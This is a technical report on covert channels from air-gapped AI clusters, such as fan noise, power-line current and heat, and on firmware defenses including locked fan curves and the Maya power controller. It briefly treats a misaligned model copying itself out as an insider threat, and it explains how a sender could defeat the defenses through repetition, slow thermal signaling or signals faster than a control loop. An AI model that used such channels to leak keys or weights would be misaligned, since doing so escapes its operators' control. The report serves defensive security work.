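# Firmware controls on fans, clocks and power draw as a defense against covert channels from air-gapped AI clusters

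## How software turns fans, lights, clocks and power draw into signals

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected computer and less trusted systems. Armed forces, banks and operators of critical infrastructure air-gap their most sensitive machines, and some security engineers now want the same for the clusters that train and run the most capable AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for laboratories that expect attacks from the best-resourced states. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that RAND (2024), an American research organization, set out in a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that hold a trained model's abilities.

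An air gap stops network traffic, but the machine behind it still makes noise, warms the room, blinks its lights and draws an uneven current from the wall. These effects are called emanations, meaning any sound, light, heat, field or change in current that leaves equipment and depends on what the equipment is doing. Software influences all of them, so a program inside the gap can use them to signal to someone outside it. One defense uses firmware, the low-level code stored in a device that runs its hardware beneath the operating system. Firmware settings can fix a fan's speed or a processor's clock rate, smooth a chip's power draw, or block software from changing any of these.

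### An infected machine and a receiver nearby

The attack works only if malware is already running on the isolated machine and a receiver is close enough to detect the sound, light or other signals the machine gives off.

The first is plausible. *BeatCoin* (Guri, 2018), a study of offline cryptocurrency wallets, lists the known routes: infected USB drives, which the Stuxnet worm used, and tampered copies of an operating system or application that the owner installs in good faith. An AI cluster has additional routes because it takes in servers, accelerators, drivers and training data from many suppliers. The model itself might also be the sender. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat, though they leave defenses specific to that case to later revisions of their standard.

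Malware on an air-gapped computer has no route to the internet, so the attacker also needs a receiver to pick up its signals. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) used a mobile phone in the same room as the infected computer, and assumed that the attacker had infected the phone too. Other researchers have used cameras trained on indicator lights, clamps around power cables, and the temperature sensors of a second computer next to the first. A phone is a plausible receiver in an office but a poor one in a guarded data hall, where thousands of server fans run at once and the operator may ban wireless devices. A clamp on an electrical panel outside the secured room seems a more serious worry there, because an electrician might reach the panel without entering the hall.

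A covert channel is a path by which a program deliberately sends information through something not meant for communication. In the fan experiment, for example, malware sent passwords and encryption keys to the phone by changing the fan's speed. A side channel is information that leaks from normal operation without any sender intending it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a literature survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a well-known case. In 2013, researchers including the cryptographer Adi Shamir recovered encryption keys from a computer with no malware on it by listening to the faint high-pitched sound its electrical components made while its processor worked with the key.

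The literature does not always distinguish "covert channel" from "side channel". MIRI also uses "side channel" for deliberate transmission, and RAND classes both as side-channel attacks. The difference matters to a defender because someone exploiting a side channel can use only what the workload happens to emit, whereas malware can repeat its message, slow down when the room is noisy, and switch to another emanation when one stops. A setting that blurs an accidental leak may therefore be much less effective against a sender that adapts.

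### Direct and indirect senders

Malware can create a signal by sending a command to a device or just by raising and lowering the processor's load. Most of the firmware discussion below depends on which method the malware uses.

A direct sender commands a device, as when malware changes a fan's speed, switches a keyboard's lock light on and off, or rewrites the power limit of a graphics processor (GPU). In a desktop computer, one wire to the fan carries the speed setting, and Guri and colleagues note that software can change the setting from within the operating system if a suitable driver is present. The frequency of a fan's main tone, in hertz, is the number of blades multiplied by the revolutions per minute and divided by 60, so a seven-blade fan produces a tone near 117 hertz at 1,000 revolutions per minute and near 187 hertz at 1,600. A microphone that can tell the two tones apart can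 receive data.

The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, usually sets a server's fan speeds. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the BMC as a service processor that runs independently of the server's operating system, applies firmware updates, and collects readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. Administrators reach it over a dedicated management network, which is called out-of-band control, while control from the server's operating system is called in-band. Normally, nobody sends a fan command, and the speed follows a fan curve, a rule that sets fan speed from measured temperature.

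An indirect sender uses that automatic behavior by varying only its own computation. Heavy work draws more current, the extra power turns into heat, and the fan curve raises the fan speed in response. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) built such a sender in *PowerHammer*. Their malware raised and lowered the load on the processor, and a tap clamped around the power line picked up the changes in current. The malware did not have to write to a fan register or a power limit, because any program that is allowed to run can vary how much work it gives the processor.

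The fan inside a desktop's power supply has its own internal controller, which software usually cannot reach, so Guri and colleagues left it out of their study. A direct sender cannot control such a fan. But if the controller speeds the fan up when the supply runs hot, an indirect sender can still change the fan's speed, slowly, by running a program that heats the supply. Locking out commands therefore stops only direct senders. To stop an indirect sender, a setting has to break the link between the computation and the physical quantity.

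A control's effect also depends on which stage it acts on. Current responds to load almost at once, metal takes seconds or longer to warm, and the fan reacts only after that. Holding the fan at a fixed speed removes the fan signal, but the current in the power cable still varies with load. Controlling the GPU's power draw acts much earlier, so it reduces the swings in current and most of the heat and fan changes that follow.

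Software can control some emanations either by direct command or by changing its workload. A program can command a keyboard light, but the activity light on a disk or network switch normally follows traffic, so malware can blink it by moving data. Guri and colleagues point out that an observer expects activity lights to flicker and has no reason to be suspicious, whereas a flashing caps-lock light looks odd. Software can also change a processor's clock frequency in either way, by requesting a frequency or by changing the load and letting the chip adjust.

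### What a firmware control can do about it

A firmware control can act on a quantity such as fan speed or power draw in four ways. It can reject the operating system's requests to change the fan speed or the power limit. It can hold the quantity constant, as when an operator runs every fan at one speed whatever the temperature. It can limit how fast the quantity changes, for example by capping how many watts per second a GPU's draw may rise or fall. Or it can randomize the quantity by adding variation that the malware did not choose, which the receiver cannot predict.

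A standard result in communication theory, which MIRI makes the basis of its survey, gives a common measure for these. The Shannon–Hartley theorem sets the highest rate at which anyone can send data over a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B the range of frequencies available to the sender in hertz, S the power of the signal at the receiver and N the power of the noise. Refusing the command removes a direct sender's signal. Holding the quantity constant shrinks S for both kinds of sender, to the extent that it stays constant. A limit on the rate of change mostly shrinks B by removing fast variations. Randomizing raises N, but only if the receiver cannot predict the added noise and subtract it. C stays above zero as long as S does, so a control that only weakens the signal slows the message but may not stop it.

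Holding a GPU's power draw steady requires choosing a level. The natural reference point is the thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that the maker rates the chip to draw and its cooling to remove. A level near the TDP leaves malware little room to vary the draw, but it wastes electricity whenever the real work needs less. A low level saves electricity but also slows the real work. The choice is harder for large AI training runs because they are usually synchronous, meaning that all GPUs finish a step and exchange results before any of them starts the next. If a firmware setting slows one GPU, all the others wait for it, so a delay too short to notice on an office computer can idle thousands of chips.

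### Keys against weights

The usefulness of such a channel to an attacker depends on the size of the secret. In the fan experiment, the malware sent up to 900 bits an hour. At that rate, a typical 256-bit encryption key takes about 17 minutes to send. The power-line malware reached 1,000 bits a second with the tap on the cable feeding the computer, which sends the key in about a quarter of a second. With the tap at the building's main electrical panel, it reached 10 bits a second, and the key takes about 26 seconds.

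Model weights are far larger. RAND puts those of frontier models in the terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 250 years to send at 1,000 bits a second. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would still leave more than 60 years. The table compares these times with those for a 10-kilobyte file, roughly a few pages of plain text. For comparison, its last row shows BitJabber, an experiment cited by MIRI in which software made a computer's ordinary memory chips emit a radio signal that carried 300,000 bits a second at very close range. All the times leave out error correction, which would lengthen them.

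| Channel and rate | 256-bit key | 10-kilobyte file | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise, 15 bits a minute | 17 minutes | 3.7 days | about 1 million years |
| Current at the building panel, 10 bits a second | 26 seconds | 2.2 hours | about 25,000 years |
| Current at the computer's cable, 1,000 bits a second | 0.26 seconds | 80 seconds | about 250 years |
| Radio from memory chips, 300,000 bits a second | under 1 millisecond | 0.3 seconds | about 10 months |

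Controls on fans, lights, clocks and power draw therefore mainly protect keys and other short secrets. The weights are already safe from these channels because of their size.

That conclusion rests on the rates that researchers have shown with unmodified hardware and a single sender. MIRI calculates a theoretical ceiling of between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second for a much stronger attacker, one who measures each of the 64 power cables feeding a group of eight AI racks separately and uses the whole band of about 10 kilohertz that commercial power-line filters let through. At the upper figure, sending a terabyte would take about three weeks. No real device reaches its theoretical capacity, and the attacker in MIRI's scenario owns the building, can hide transmitters inside the servers and is trying to deceive an international inspector. For malware planted by an outsider, the 250-year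 figure is much more realistic, though it comes from one demonstrated attack and is not a physical limit.

The same scenario leads MIRI to accept leaks of a few thousand bits a second. The inspector wants to know whether the owner is secretly training or running models, and at 5,000 bits a second even a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take over three years to leak. An operator guarding a key cannot accept that rate, because the key would leak in a twentieth of a second.

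A stolen key is useful only if the attacker can also get the data it decrypts. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizing RAND's list of attacks, describes a side-channel attack that takes the key to the weights, while the weights themselves leave by some other path. The SL5 standard creates one such path by capping the outbound bandwidth of the enclaves that hold weights and sending larger transfers out on encrypted physical media. Someone who stole one of those drives would need only a 256-bit key to read terabytes of data. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI accelerators to keep their keys in hardware and decrypt data only inside the chip, so that malware on the host server would have no key to send. They add that commercial accelerators do not yet meet the standard's requirements.

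Some secrets are larger than a key but smaller than a set of weights. RAND notes that a model's architecture is far smaller than its weights and much easier to get out, even in an engineer's memory. A later RAND report separately covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. If the essential idea fits in 10 kilobytes, sending it would take most of a working week over the fan channel and a little over a minute over the power cable.

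### What guidance for AI data centers says about emanations

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and one of them is side-channel attacks "including through leaked emanations", for which it uses the old US government codename TEMPEST. Before listing a method, RAND's researchers wanted evidence of real use, testimony from several experts that it had been used in secret, or a majority view that it was new but likely, so the entry is more than speculation. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about how feasible ordinary hacking is but differed widely about side channels. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, keeps the same entry in a later plan, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

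The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, requires radio shielding around the secured area, dedicated power conditioning to defeat analysis of the power line, walls that dampen sound, a ban on wireless devices, and shielded enclosures for the racks that process the most sensitive models. These measures weaken an emanation after it has left the server, while firmware settings act on the fan or chip that produces it. An operator could use both.

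General federal guidance is narrower. NIST's security control on leakage by emanation, as it appears in Open Security Architecture's *PE-19 Information Leakage*, covers electromagnetic signals but does not mention sound or heat. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building, power and cooling of AI data centers to a separate NIST effort and treat side channels mostly as a danger between customers who share hardware.

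Shielding is known to be weak at low frequencies, and indirect senders can exploit this. MIRI cites an experiment called ODINI, in which malware varied the load on a processor's cores to change the magnetic field around the computer. The signal passed through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and carried 40 bits a second over 1.5 meters. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key takes about six and a half seconds. Guards and locked doors make it difficult to place a receiver within about arm's reach of the cage, but the cage would not have protected the key. Refusing commands to fans and lights would not have helped either, because the malware gave none. Of the firmware controls, only one that steadied or disguised the processor's current could have weakened the signal at its source.

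## Holding a signal constant compared with adding noise to it

A defense that steadies a processor's current works differently from one that disguises it. The power that a receiver can measure has two parts:

P(t) = W(t) + D(t)

A computer's total power draw at time t is P(t) = W(t) + D(t), where W(t) is the power its programs draw, including any malware, and D(t) is the power the defense adds, or removes by slowing the processor. The defense can hold P constant by adjusting D to offset changes in W, or add noise by choosing D at random, independently of W. An operator has the same choice with a fan's speed or a processor's clock.

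A constant output carries no information, because the receiver gets the same reading whether or not the malware is sending. To hold the output constant, the defense must cancel every change in the workload's signal, so it has to know that signal at each moment. Adding noise is easier because it doesn't require this knowledge. But it leaves the workload's signal at full strength, and a receiver that can separate that signal from the noise gets the message.

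### How far noise slows a sender

The Shannon–Hartley formula, C = B × log₂(1 + S/N), shows how much a given amount of noise slows a sender. If the signal power S is 20 times the noise power N, each hertz of bandwidth B carries at most log₂(21), or about 4.4, bits a second. Ten times the noise cuts the ratio to 2 and the limit to 1.6 bits, and a hundred times the noise cuts the limit to 0.26. The table applies these figures to a sender with a band of 10 hertz.

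| Noise power | S/N | Bits per second per hertz | Time to send a 256-bit key over 10 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | 20 | 4.4 | 6 seconds |
| 10 times | 2 | 1.6 | 16 seconds |
| 100 times | 0.2 | 0.26 | 97 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 0.02 | 0.029 | 15 minutes |

The first tenfold increase in noise reduces the data rate by the smallest proportion, because the rate falls only logarithmically while the signal is still stronger than the noise. Once the noise is well above the signal, another tenfold increase cuts the rate to roughly a tenth.

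Large amounts of noise are also hard to produce. S and N scale with the square of the swings in power draw, so raising N a hundredfold takes swings ten times as large. The defense has to make those swings on the same chip as the malware, within the same range between idle and full power. If the malware can use most of that range, random extra work cannot make N much larger than S.

In *Your Noise, My Signal*, Shao, Islam and Ren (2020) tested random extra work as a defense against a real covert channel. Their malware varied the processor load of a desktop computer, which changed the size of the voltage ripples that its power supply put on the building's wiring. A receiver plugged into another outlet, 27.4 meters away, read 28.48 bits a second from the ripples. As the defense, the team ran a program that started heavy computations at random times. The computer drew about 28 watts when idle,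 and the program had to add over 20 watts to make the receiver get more than 30% of the bits wrong.

Pure guessing gets half the bits wrong, so a signal with a 30% error rate still carries some information. If the errors are independent, a sender with good error correction can in theory keep about 12% of its original rate. That is 3.4 bits a second here, enough to send a 256-bit key in about 75 seconds. *TurboCC* (2020), a study of a covert channel based on processor clock frequency, likewise found that artificial load cut the channel's throughput but could significantly reduce performance.

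The simplest way for a sender to overcome noise is to repeat the message. When the receiver adds up n copies, the signal's swings line up, so its amplitude grows by a factor of n and its power by a factor of n². The noise differs from copy to copy and partly cancels, so its power grows only by a factor of n. The signal-to-noise power ratio therefore rises by a factor of n²/n = n. A hundred repetitions raise a ratio of 0.2 back to 20.

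At the 100-times noise level, the sender in the table would need about ten minutes to send the key by repeating every bit a hundred times, while an ideal code would take 97 seconds. The noise therefore doesn't protect the key from an attacker who can wait ten minutes.

Averaging removes noise only if the noise is independent from one repetition to the next. A defense could alter the signal the same way each time so that the change would not average out, but an attacker could then learn the change. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes such a failure on programmable chips running AI models. The defense changed every image by one fixed rule to obscure what the chip's power trace revealed, and attackers defeated it by retraining their classifiers on the altered data.

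After researchers stole secrets by reading the energy counters in Intel's processors, Intel added random noise to the values that software can read when its protected-memory feature, SGX, is on, but it added too little. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of such attacks, puts the resulting variation at 5 to 10% and reports that the noise stops working once an attacker collects enough measurements. The noise would do even less against a clamp on the power cable, because it changes the reading but not the actual current.

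*Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection* (2025) calculates how to distribute a limited amount of noise so that it hides the most information, and finds that this works better than spreading the noise evenly. The method helps most against accidental leaks, because the defender can measure in advance where the information is. Malware could move its signal to wherever the noise is weakest.

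### Why a controller cannot hold power perfectly constant

A controller that holds power at a fixed level has to measure a deviation before it can correct one. Suppose it takes a reading every 20 milliseconds and a program starts a heavy computation just after a reading. The draw stays high until the next reading and then until the correction takes effect. When the computation stops, the draw dips in the same way. The power trace is then flat except for a small spike or dip at every change in the workload. A receiver can use these to work out when the load rose and fell, which may be all the information it needs.

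A simple controller leaves much of the original shape in the measured power, as well as spikes, because its corrections are always one step late. It may measure a shortfall of 10 watts and add 10 watts of filler work while the program's own draw rises by 5, so the total overshoots. It then corrects for the overshoot just as the program's draw changes again. A controller that predicts how the draw will respond gets closer to the target, and a faster one makes the spikes shorter, but neither can correct a change before it happens.

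Some designs avoid the delay by acting before any signal leaves the chip. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI chips, describes balanced logic, circuits in which every operation switches the same number of bits, whatever the data. Balanced logic requires a new chip and hides the data but not the workload, because a busy circuit still draws more power than an idle one.

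Timing is easier to hold constant than power, because a memory controller can delay a finished response, while a power controller cannot hold back current that the chip has already drawn. *Defensive ML* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who learns a secret bit from how long a computer's memory takes to respond. The simplest defense in the paper held back every response until a fixed minimum time had passed. With an average added delay of 88 processor cycles, the attacker did no better than guessing, and memory-heavy programs ran 17% slower.

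Another way to avoid the delay is to keep the processor constantly busy, so that malware has little room to raise the load. GPU power floors, covered in a later section, use a similar principle. Kaspersky's *Radio leaks*, an account of Guri's radio-emission attack *COVID-bit* (2022), recommends filling the processor with other tasks, which it describes as wasteful but reliable. "Reliable" is probably too strong, because different instructions draw different amounts of power even in a busy processor. In one experiment, three short loops, each repeating a different instruction, produced three distinguishable power traces. Malware that cannot change the load might therefore still send a signal by changing which instructions it runs.

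### Maya, a controller with a moving target

*Maya*, a system from the University of Illinois (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2019), is the best-documented attempt to combine the two strategies. It uses a controller to hold a processor's power close to a target that changes at random. The researchers built it as privileged software on two Intel machines, a six-core desktop and a twenty-core server, and noted that simple hardware could do the same job.

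Every 20 milliseconds, Maya reads the processor's energy counters and compares the power with the target. It then adjusts three things:

- the clock frequency, together with the voltage, in steps of 0.1 gigahertz;
- the share of time that the processor must sit idle, from 0 to 48%;
- the amount of filler work, from 0 to 100%, which a program called the balloon supplies by doing arithmetic in a loop.

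Maya needs both idling and filler because idling can only lower the power and filler can only raise it. Changing the frequency alone would not be enough because it has a large effect on programs that compute heavily but a small effect on those that mostly wait for memory.

The controller chooses all three settings together. To design it, the team ran four training programs while varying the settings, then fitted a model that predicts power from recent power readings and settings. From this model they derived a controller that combines the latest error with a record of past errors, stored as 11 numbers. Each decision takes about 200 simple arithmetic operations and less than a microsecond. Reading the sensors and changing the settings take much longer, which limits how fast the loop can run. The design allowed power to deviate from the target by up to 10%.

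The moving target follows this formula:

target = offset + amplitude × sin(2πt / period) + random noise

Maya redraws the offset, amplitude, period and noise level at random every 6 to 120 readings (roughly 0.1 to 2.4 seconds). The target never exceeds the processor's TDP. The team chose this shape to resemble the power trace of a real program. The shifting offset imitates a program moving between phases, and the sine wave imitates its loops, which would otherwise stand out as peaks in the frequency spectrum.

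To test Maya, the team trained a neural network to identify from the power trace alone which of eight programs was running, using 1,000 runs of each program. With Maya off, the network was right 92% of the time, compared with 13% by chance, even though the team varied the clock frequency and idle time from run to run.

The same network scored only 12% when Maya held power at a constant target, but an attacker who knows about the defense can train on defended traces. When the team did that, accuracy rose to 67% against the constant target and reached only 20% against the moving target. If the network's wrong guesses were spread evenly, it got about 1.2 bits of information from each trace with the constant target and about 0.03 bits with the moving one.

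The constant target failed partly because of the delay described above, and partly because every run of a program left the same small errors, which the network could learn. The team confirmed this by averaging 1,000 traces of each program. One program's pattern was still visible with the constant target, but the averages of different programs were indistinguishable with the moving target. The moving target averages out like any other noise, so this result depended on the controller removing most of the programs' own variation. In the capacity formula, the controller reduced S and the moving target raised N.

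Programs took 100% longer on average with the constant target, which also leaked more, and 50% longer with the moving one. The constant target was below the power the programs would have drawn at full speed, so it slowed them the whole time, whereas the moving target sometimes let them run at high power.

The peer-reviewed version of *Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) added a third computer, a defense that randomly changed the frequency, idle time and filler without measuring the power, and an attacker who identified web pages from a meter at the wall outlet. In every test below, the attacker trained on defended traces.

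| Test | Chance | Random settings | Constant target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 programs (2019) | 13% | not tested | 67% | 20% |
| 3 videos (2019) | 33% | not tested | 79% | 39% |
| 11 programs (2021) | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| 4 videos (2021) | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 web pages, from the wall outlet (2021) | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

Random settings did almost nothing to hide the 11 programs and more than doubled their run times. This is the clearest evidence in the study against adding noise without feedback. In the four-video test, however, a constant target leaked more than random settings, because the remaining peaks stood out against a flat background. An operator who holds a signal almost constant may make the remaining variation easier to read.

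The moving target's 14% in the program test is also closer to a full success than it looks, because a network that the team trained on the target alone, which had no connection to the program, scored 12%. Run times rose by 47%, but average power fell by 29%, so each job used about the same energy as before.

Later work by some of the same researchers found weaknesses in Maya. Nam and colleagues ran it on a newer Intel processor and attacked it with several classifiers. Two of them were about 11% accurate at telling ten programs apart, where chance is 10%, but a stronger type of neural network reached 22%. The controller sometimes missed its power target when a program's activity changed. If that happened during a long, slow stretch of the target, an attacker could tell how long the program had run. Maya also raised average power from 48 watts to 95. Nam and colleagues replaced the random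 target with one that a neural network generated from recent power readings, which cut the best attacker's accuracy to 17% and average power to 66 watts.

### Maya's method against a deliberate sender

These classifiers were reading side channels, so the programs they identified were not trying to send a signal. The programs' telltale patterns lasted much longer than Maya's 20-millisecond loop, which is why attackers in the 2021 tests who sampled the power every 2 milliseconds did no better than those who sampled every 20. Malware using a covert channel, however, can choose both the speed and the form of its signal.

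In the one direct test on a covert channel, Shao and colleagues tried both random extra work and a version of Maya that set a new random power target between 35 and 85 watts every 40 milliseconds and used feedback to follow it. With Maya, the receiver recovered nothing because it could no longer detect even the known opening sequence that it used to tune itself. Random extra work only raised the error rate, and it used more power than Maya did.

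The overhead depended on what else the computer was doing. Word processing and web browsing drew more power than usual but showed no noticeable slowdown. A machine-learning training job needed more power than the lower targets allowed, so it ran slower. An AI cluster is more like the training job, and random delays on one GPU would hold up all the others in a synchronous run.

This result is encouraging, but Shao and colleagues do not report testing the defense against a sender that had adapted to it. Each bit lasted about 33 milliseconds, close to the 40 milliseconds between changes of target, so the timing favored the defense.

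A faster sender would be harder to stop. Maya reads the power 50 times a second, so it can neither follow nor imitate variations faster than 25 hertz. Its filler and idle periods add some faster noise, but that noise was not designed to hide signals. With a signal 20 times as strong as the noise, a 25-hertz band carries at most 110 bits a second. The power-line malware of Guri, Zadov and colleagues reached 1,000 bits a second. Sending that much within 25 hertz would require a signal about a trillion times as strong as the noise, so the malware must have used faster variations, which Maya's loop could not have cancelled.

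Pothukuchi and colleagues exclude microsecond-scale signals from their system's scope. They suggest that a hardware controller with a response time of about 10 nanoseconds could handle these signals by inserting extra instructions directly into the processor, but they did not build one. Firmware could run a faster control loop than their software did, as long as the power sensors and the settings it adjusts respond fast enough.

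Malware can also choose from many codes. *Noise-SDR* showed that programs without special privileges can shape a computer's radio emissions into almost any kind of transmission by controlling how they use memory. Earlier attacks had mostly switched a signal on and off or alternated between two frequencies. The emission still limits power and bandwidth, but within those limits malware can use the codes that radio engineers developed for noisy channels. GPS receivers, for example, recover signals weaker than the background noise because they know the code in advance.

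Malware can also send slowly by repeating each bit many times for the receiver to average. With enough repetitions, averaging removes Maya's random target and leaves only the controller's error. Suppose the controller lets through a tenth of the malware's swing, which cuts S a hundredfold, and the moving target raises N a hundredfold. The signal-to-noise ratio then falls by a factor of 10,000, and 10,000 repetitions restore it. If each repetition lasts 33 milliseconds, one bit takes five and a half minutes and a 256-bit key takes about a day. These round numbers only illustrate the scale, and averaging 1,000 traces revealed nothing in Maya's own tests. The receiver would also have to stay in step with the sender throughout, but malware that goes unnoticed on a machine for months has time to send a key this way.

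## Fixed fan speeds and locked fan curves

A fan takes seconds to change speed, so firmware can hold it steady far more easily than Maya could hold a processor's power steady. Useful work doesn't depend on the fan changing speed either, as long as the chips always get enough air. An operator can therefore run every fan at one speed and pay for the extra electricity. It is cheaper to keep the normal fan curve and lock it so that software cannot change it. However, this stops only malware that commands the fan directly, because the fan's speed still changes with temperature.

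### How a fan makes a signal

Each time a fan blade passes a fixed part of the housing, it pushes out a pulse of air, and a steady run of pulses makes a tone. The tone's frequency in hertz is the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. A seven-blade fan therefore makes a tone of about 478 hertz at 4,100 revolutions per minute and 525 hertz at 4,500. When Guri and colleagues switched a fan between these two speeds, a phone recorded tones near 480 and 527 hertz. The formula was less accurate at low speeds. A fan switching between 1,000 and 1,600 revolutions per minute produced usable tones near 145 and 170 hertz, where the formula gives 117 and 187.

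A faster fan is also louder. Its noise energy grows with roughly the fifth power of its speed, so a fan that speeds up by 10% gives off about 60% more noise energy.

Modern case and processor fans have four wires. Two carry power, one reports the fan's speed to the motherboard, and one carries the speed setting as on-off pulses, a method called pulse-width modulation. The longer each pulse stays on, the faster the fan turns. The pulse width is normally set by a controller on the motherboard in a desktop and by the BMC in a server. A desktop user can also override it in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer.

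### What the fan experiments achieved

Guri and colleagues tested their malware, Fansmitter, on a Dell desktop in a computer lab with seven workstations, several network switches and a running air conditioner. They recorded the fan noise with a Samsung phone.

| Distance to the phone | Fan speeds (revolutions per minute) | Bits a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 meter | 1,000 and 1,600 | 3 |
| 1 meter | 4,000 and 4,250 | 15 |
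| 4 meters | 2,000 and 2,500 | 10 |
| 8 meters | 4,100 and 4,500 | 10 |

The 8-meter distance is slightly uncertain, because the abstract and a caption give 8 meters but the text beside the caption says 4.

The fan's inertia limited the transmission rate. In the fastest test, each bit took four seconds, and the fan was changing speed the whole time. The tests sent only about eight bits each, and Guri and colleagues give no error rates. Their message format uses four of every 16 bits to help the receiver tune in, so a 256-bit key would take about 23 minutes to send, compared with 17 without those extra bits.

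A fan also shakes the computer, because its weight is never perfectly balanced. The vibration repeats once per revolution, so a fan at 3,000 revolutions per minute shakes the table at 50 hertz. In *AiR-ViBeR*, Guri (2020) picked up this vibration with the motion sensor of a phone on the same table and received half a bit per second, twice Fansmitter's best rate. Phones let any app read the motion sensor without asking permission, and a web page can read it too, so the attacker might not have to infect the phone.

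With one of the desktops, seven of nine phone positions, from the top of the case to 1.6 meters away, gave no errors. The other two had error rates of 8.1% and 2.7%. The test messages were 37 bits long, so 2.7% is one wrong bit in a message.

The result is weaker evidence about malware than it looks, because Guri controlled the fan with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, wired directly to the fan's control pin. Real malware would have to get its commands past the motherboard's fan controller. The signal also depended heavily on the table. In a data center, the phone would have to touch the rack or something firmly attached to it.

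Server rooms are much louder than offices, but a microphone can still pick out the fans. In *Why Some Like It Loud*, Islam, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied fan noise as a side channel, rather than a covert channel, in a shared data center, where several tenants keep their own servers in one room. The attacker rents a rack, fixes microphones to it and listens for loud fans, which indicate that the other tenants are drawing a lot of power. The attacker then raises its own draw to overload the shared supply.

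The team set up four microphones in a university data center. A rack of 20 Dell servers acted as one neighbor, and two loudspeakers playing recorded fan noise stood in for two more. At first the air conditioning drowned out the fans, and raising the rack's power from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts barely changed the total sound energy. After the team filtered out everything below 200 hertz, the same increase multiplied the sound energy by about 1.7. Measurements in their quiet lab, where noise energy grew as the servers' power draw raised to the exponent 6.8, would predict an elevenfold increase, so the room still hid most of the signal.

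The attacker still detected 54% of the chances to cause an overload, and 48% of the attacks succeeded. Such chances existed 6.7% of the time in the year-long simulation, so the attacks succeeded about seven times as often as randomly timed ones would have. The range was a few meters, perhaps a little over ten. Most of the other racks in the room were idle, and listening would be harder in a hall full of busy servers. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) applies machine learning to the same problem, using recordings that include servers running in a real multi-tenant data center.

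In an air-gapped cluster with a single owner, an attacker can't rent the next rack and would have to smuggle in a microphone. But the study shows that an operator shouldn't count on the room's noise to hide the fans from a microphone already there.

### What a locked curve lets through

A locked curve still changes the fan's speed with temperature, but software cannot change the curve or override the speed. The argument for locking the curve is that malware must command the fan in order to send a signal, and a locked controller ignores the command.

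Whether malware can still change the fan speed depends on where the lock is. Guri and colleagues considered regulating the fan with software such as a device driver, and concluded that low-level malware could bypass it. The driver runs on the infected machine, where malware with enough privileges can switch it off. A lock in the BMC is harder to reach from the server's operating system, but it fails if the attacker also controls the BMC.

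Malware can change the fan's speed without commanding the fan, because a locked curve still follows the chip's heat. In *Temperature Attacks* (2009), Brouchier, Kean and colleagues built a covert channel between two programs on one machine, in which the sender produced heat by running massive calculations. They considered using the fan as one way for the receiver to sense the heat.

Islam and colleagues found that when the power of their Dell servers jumped from 230 to 845 watts, the fans took about 60 seconds to respond, mostly because heat had to build up first. The fans then ran very fast for a while before settling. By contrast, the fans in a set of SuperMicro servers sped up moderately at first and went faster only if the high power lasted.

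If malware spends one minute on each bit, a 256-bit key takes 4.3 hours to leak. If the chip needs another minute to cool before the next bit, the key takes 8.5 hours. Malware limited by a locked curve would then be 15 to 30 times slower than Fansmitter at its fastest, but it could still leak a key overnight.

A sender may not have to wait for the full temperature change, however. Suppose the malware alternates between heavy and light load, and the chip and its heat sink warm and cool at the same pace. The temperature then swings by this fraction of its full range:

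swing / full range = tanh(h / 2τ)

Here h is the time spent on each bit and τ is the thermal time constant, the time the chip takes to complete about 63% of a temperature change. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is roughly proportional to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 as the input grows. The table assumes τ is 30 seconds and the full temperature range between light and heavy load is 30°C.

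| Time per bit | Share of the full range | Temperature swing | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 76% | 23°C | 4.3 hours |
| 10 seconds | 17% | 5°C | 43 minutes |
| 4 seconds | 7% | 2°C | 17 minutes |

The fastest Fansmitter test sent one bit every four seconds, using a fan speed change of only 6%. At that pace, the temperature still moves by 2°C, so a curve that reacted promptly to 2°C would change the fan speed slightly with every bit. Locking a very responsive curve might therefore slow the malware less than the Dell measurements suggest. Neither Fansmitter nor AiR-ViBeR tested this, because both controlled the fan directly.

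The shape of a locked fan curve matters as much as the lock. Some curves have steps, so the fan changes speed only when the temperature crosses a threshold. Steps hide small temperature changes most of the time, but they help a sender that can hold the chip near a threshold, where a slight change in load changes the fan speed by a full step.

Hysteresis makes that harder. The fan speeds up at one temperature and slows down only at a lower one, which also keeps it from constantly switching back and forth. With a gap of 8°C and the same assumptions as in the table, the malware needs at least 16 seconds to send each bit and about 70 minutes to send the key.

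Slow averaging is more effective. If the controller responds to the average temperature over the past minute, the swings from 4-second and 10-second bits almost vanish, while a little over half of the swing from 60-second bits remains. The fan also reacts late to real work, so the chip runs hotter for a minute or so after the load rises. An operator who wants to keep the fan curve can combine averaging with hysteresis to limit the malware to perhaps one bit per minute, but cannot stop it from transmitting.

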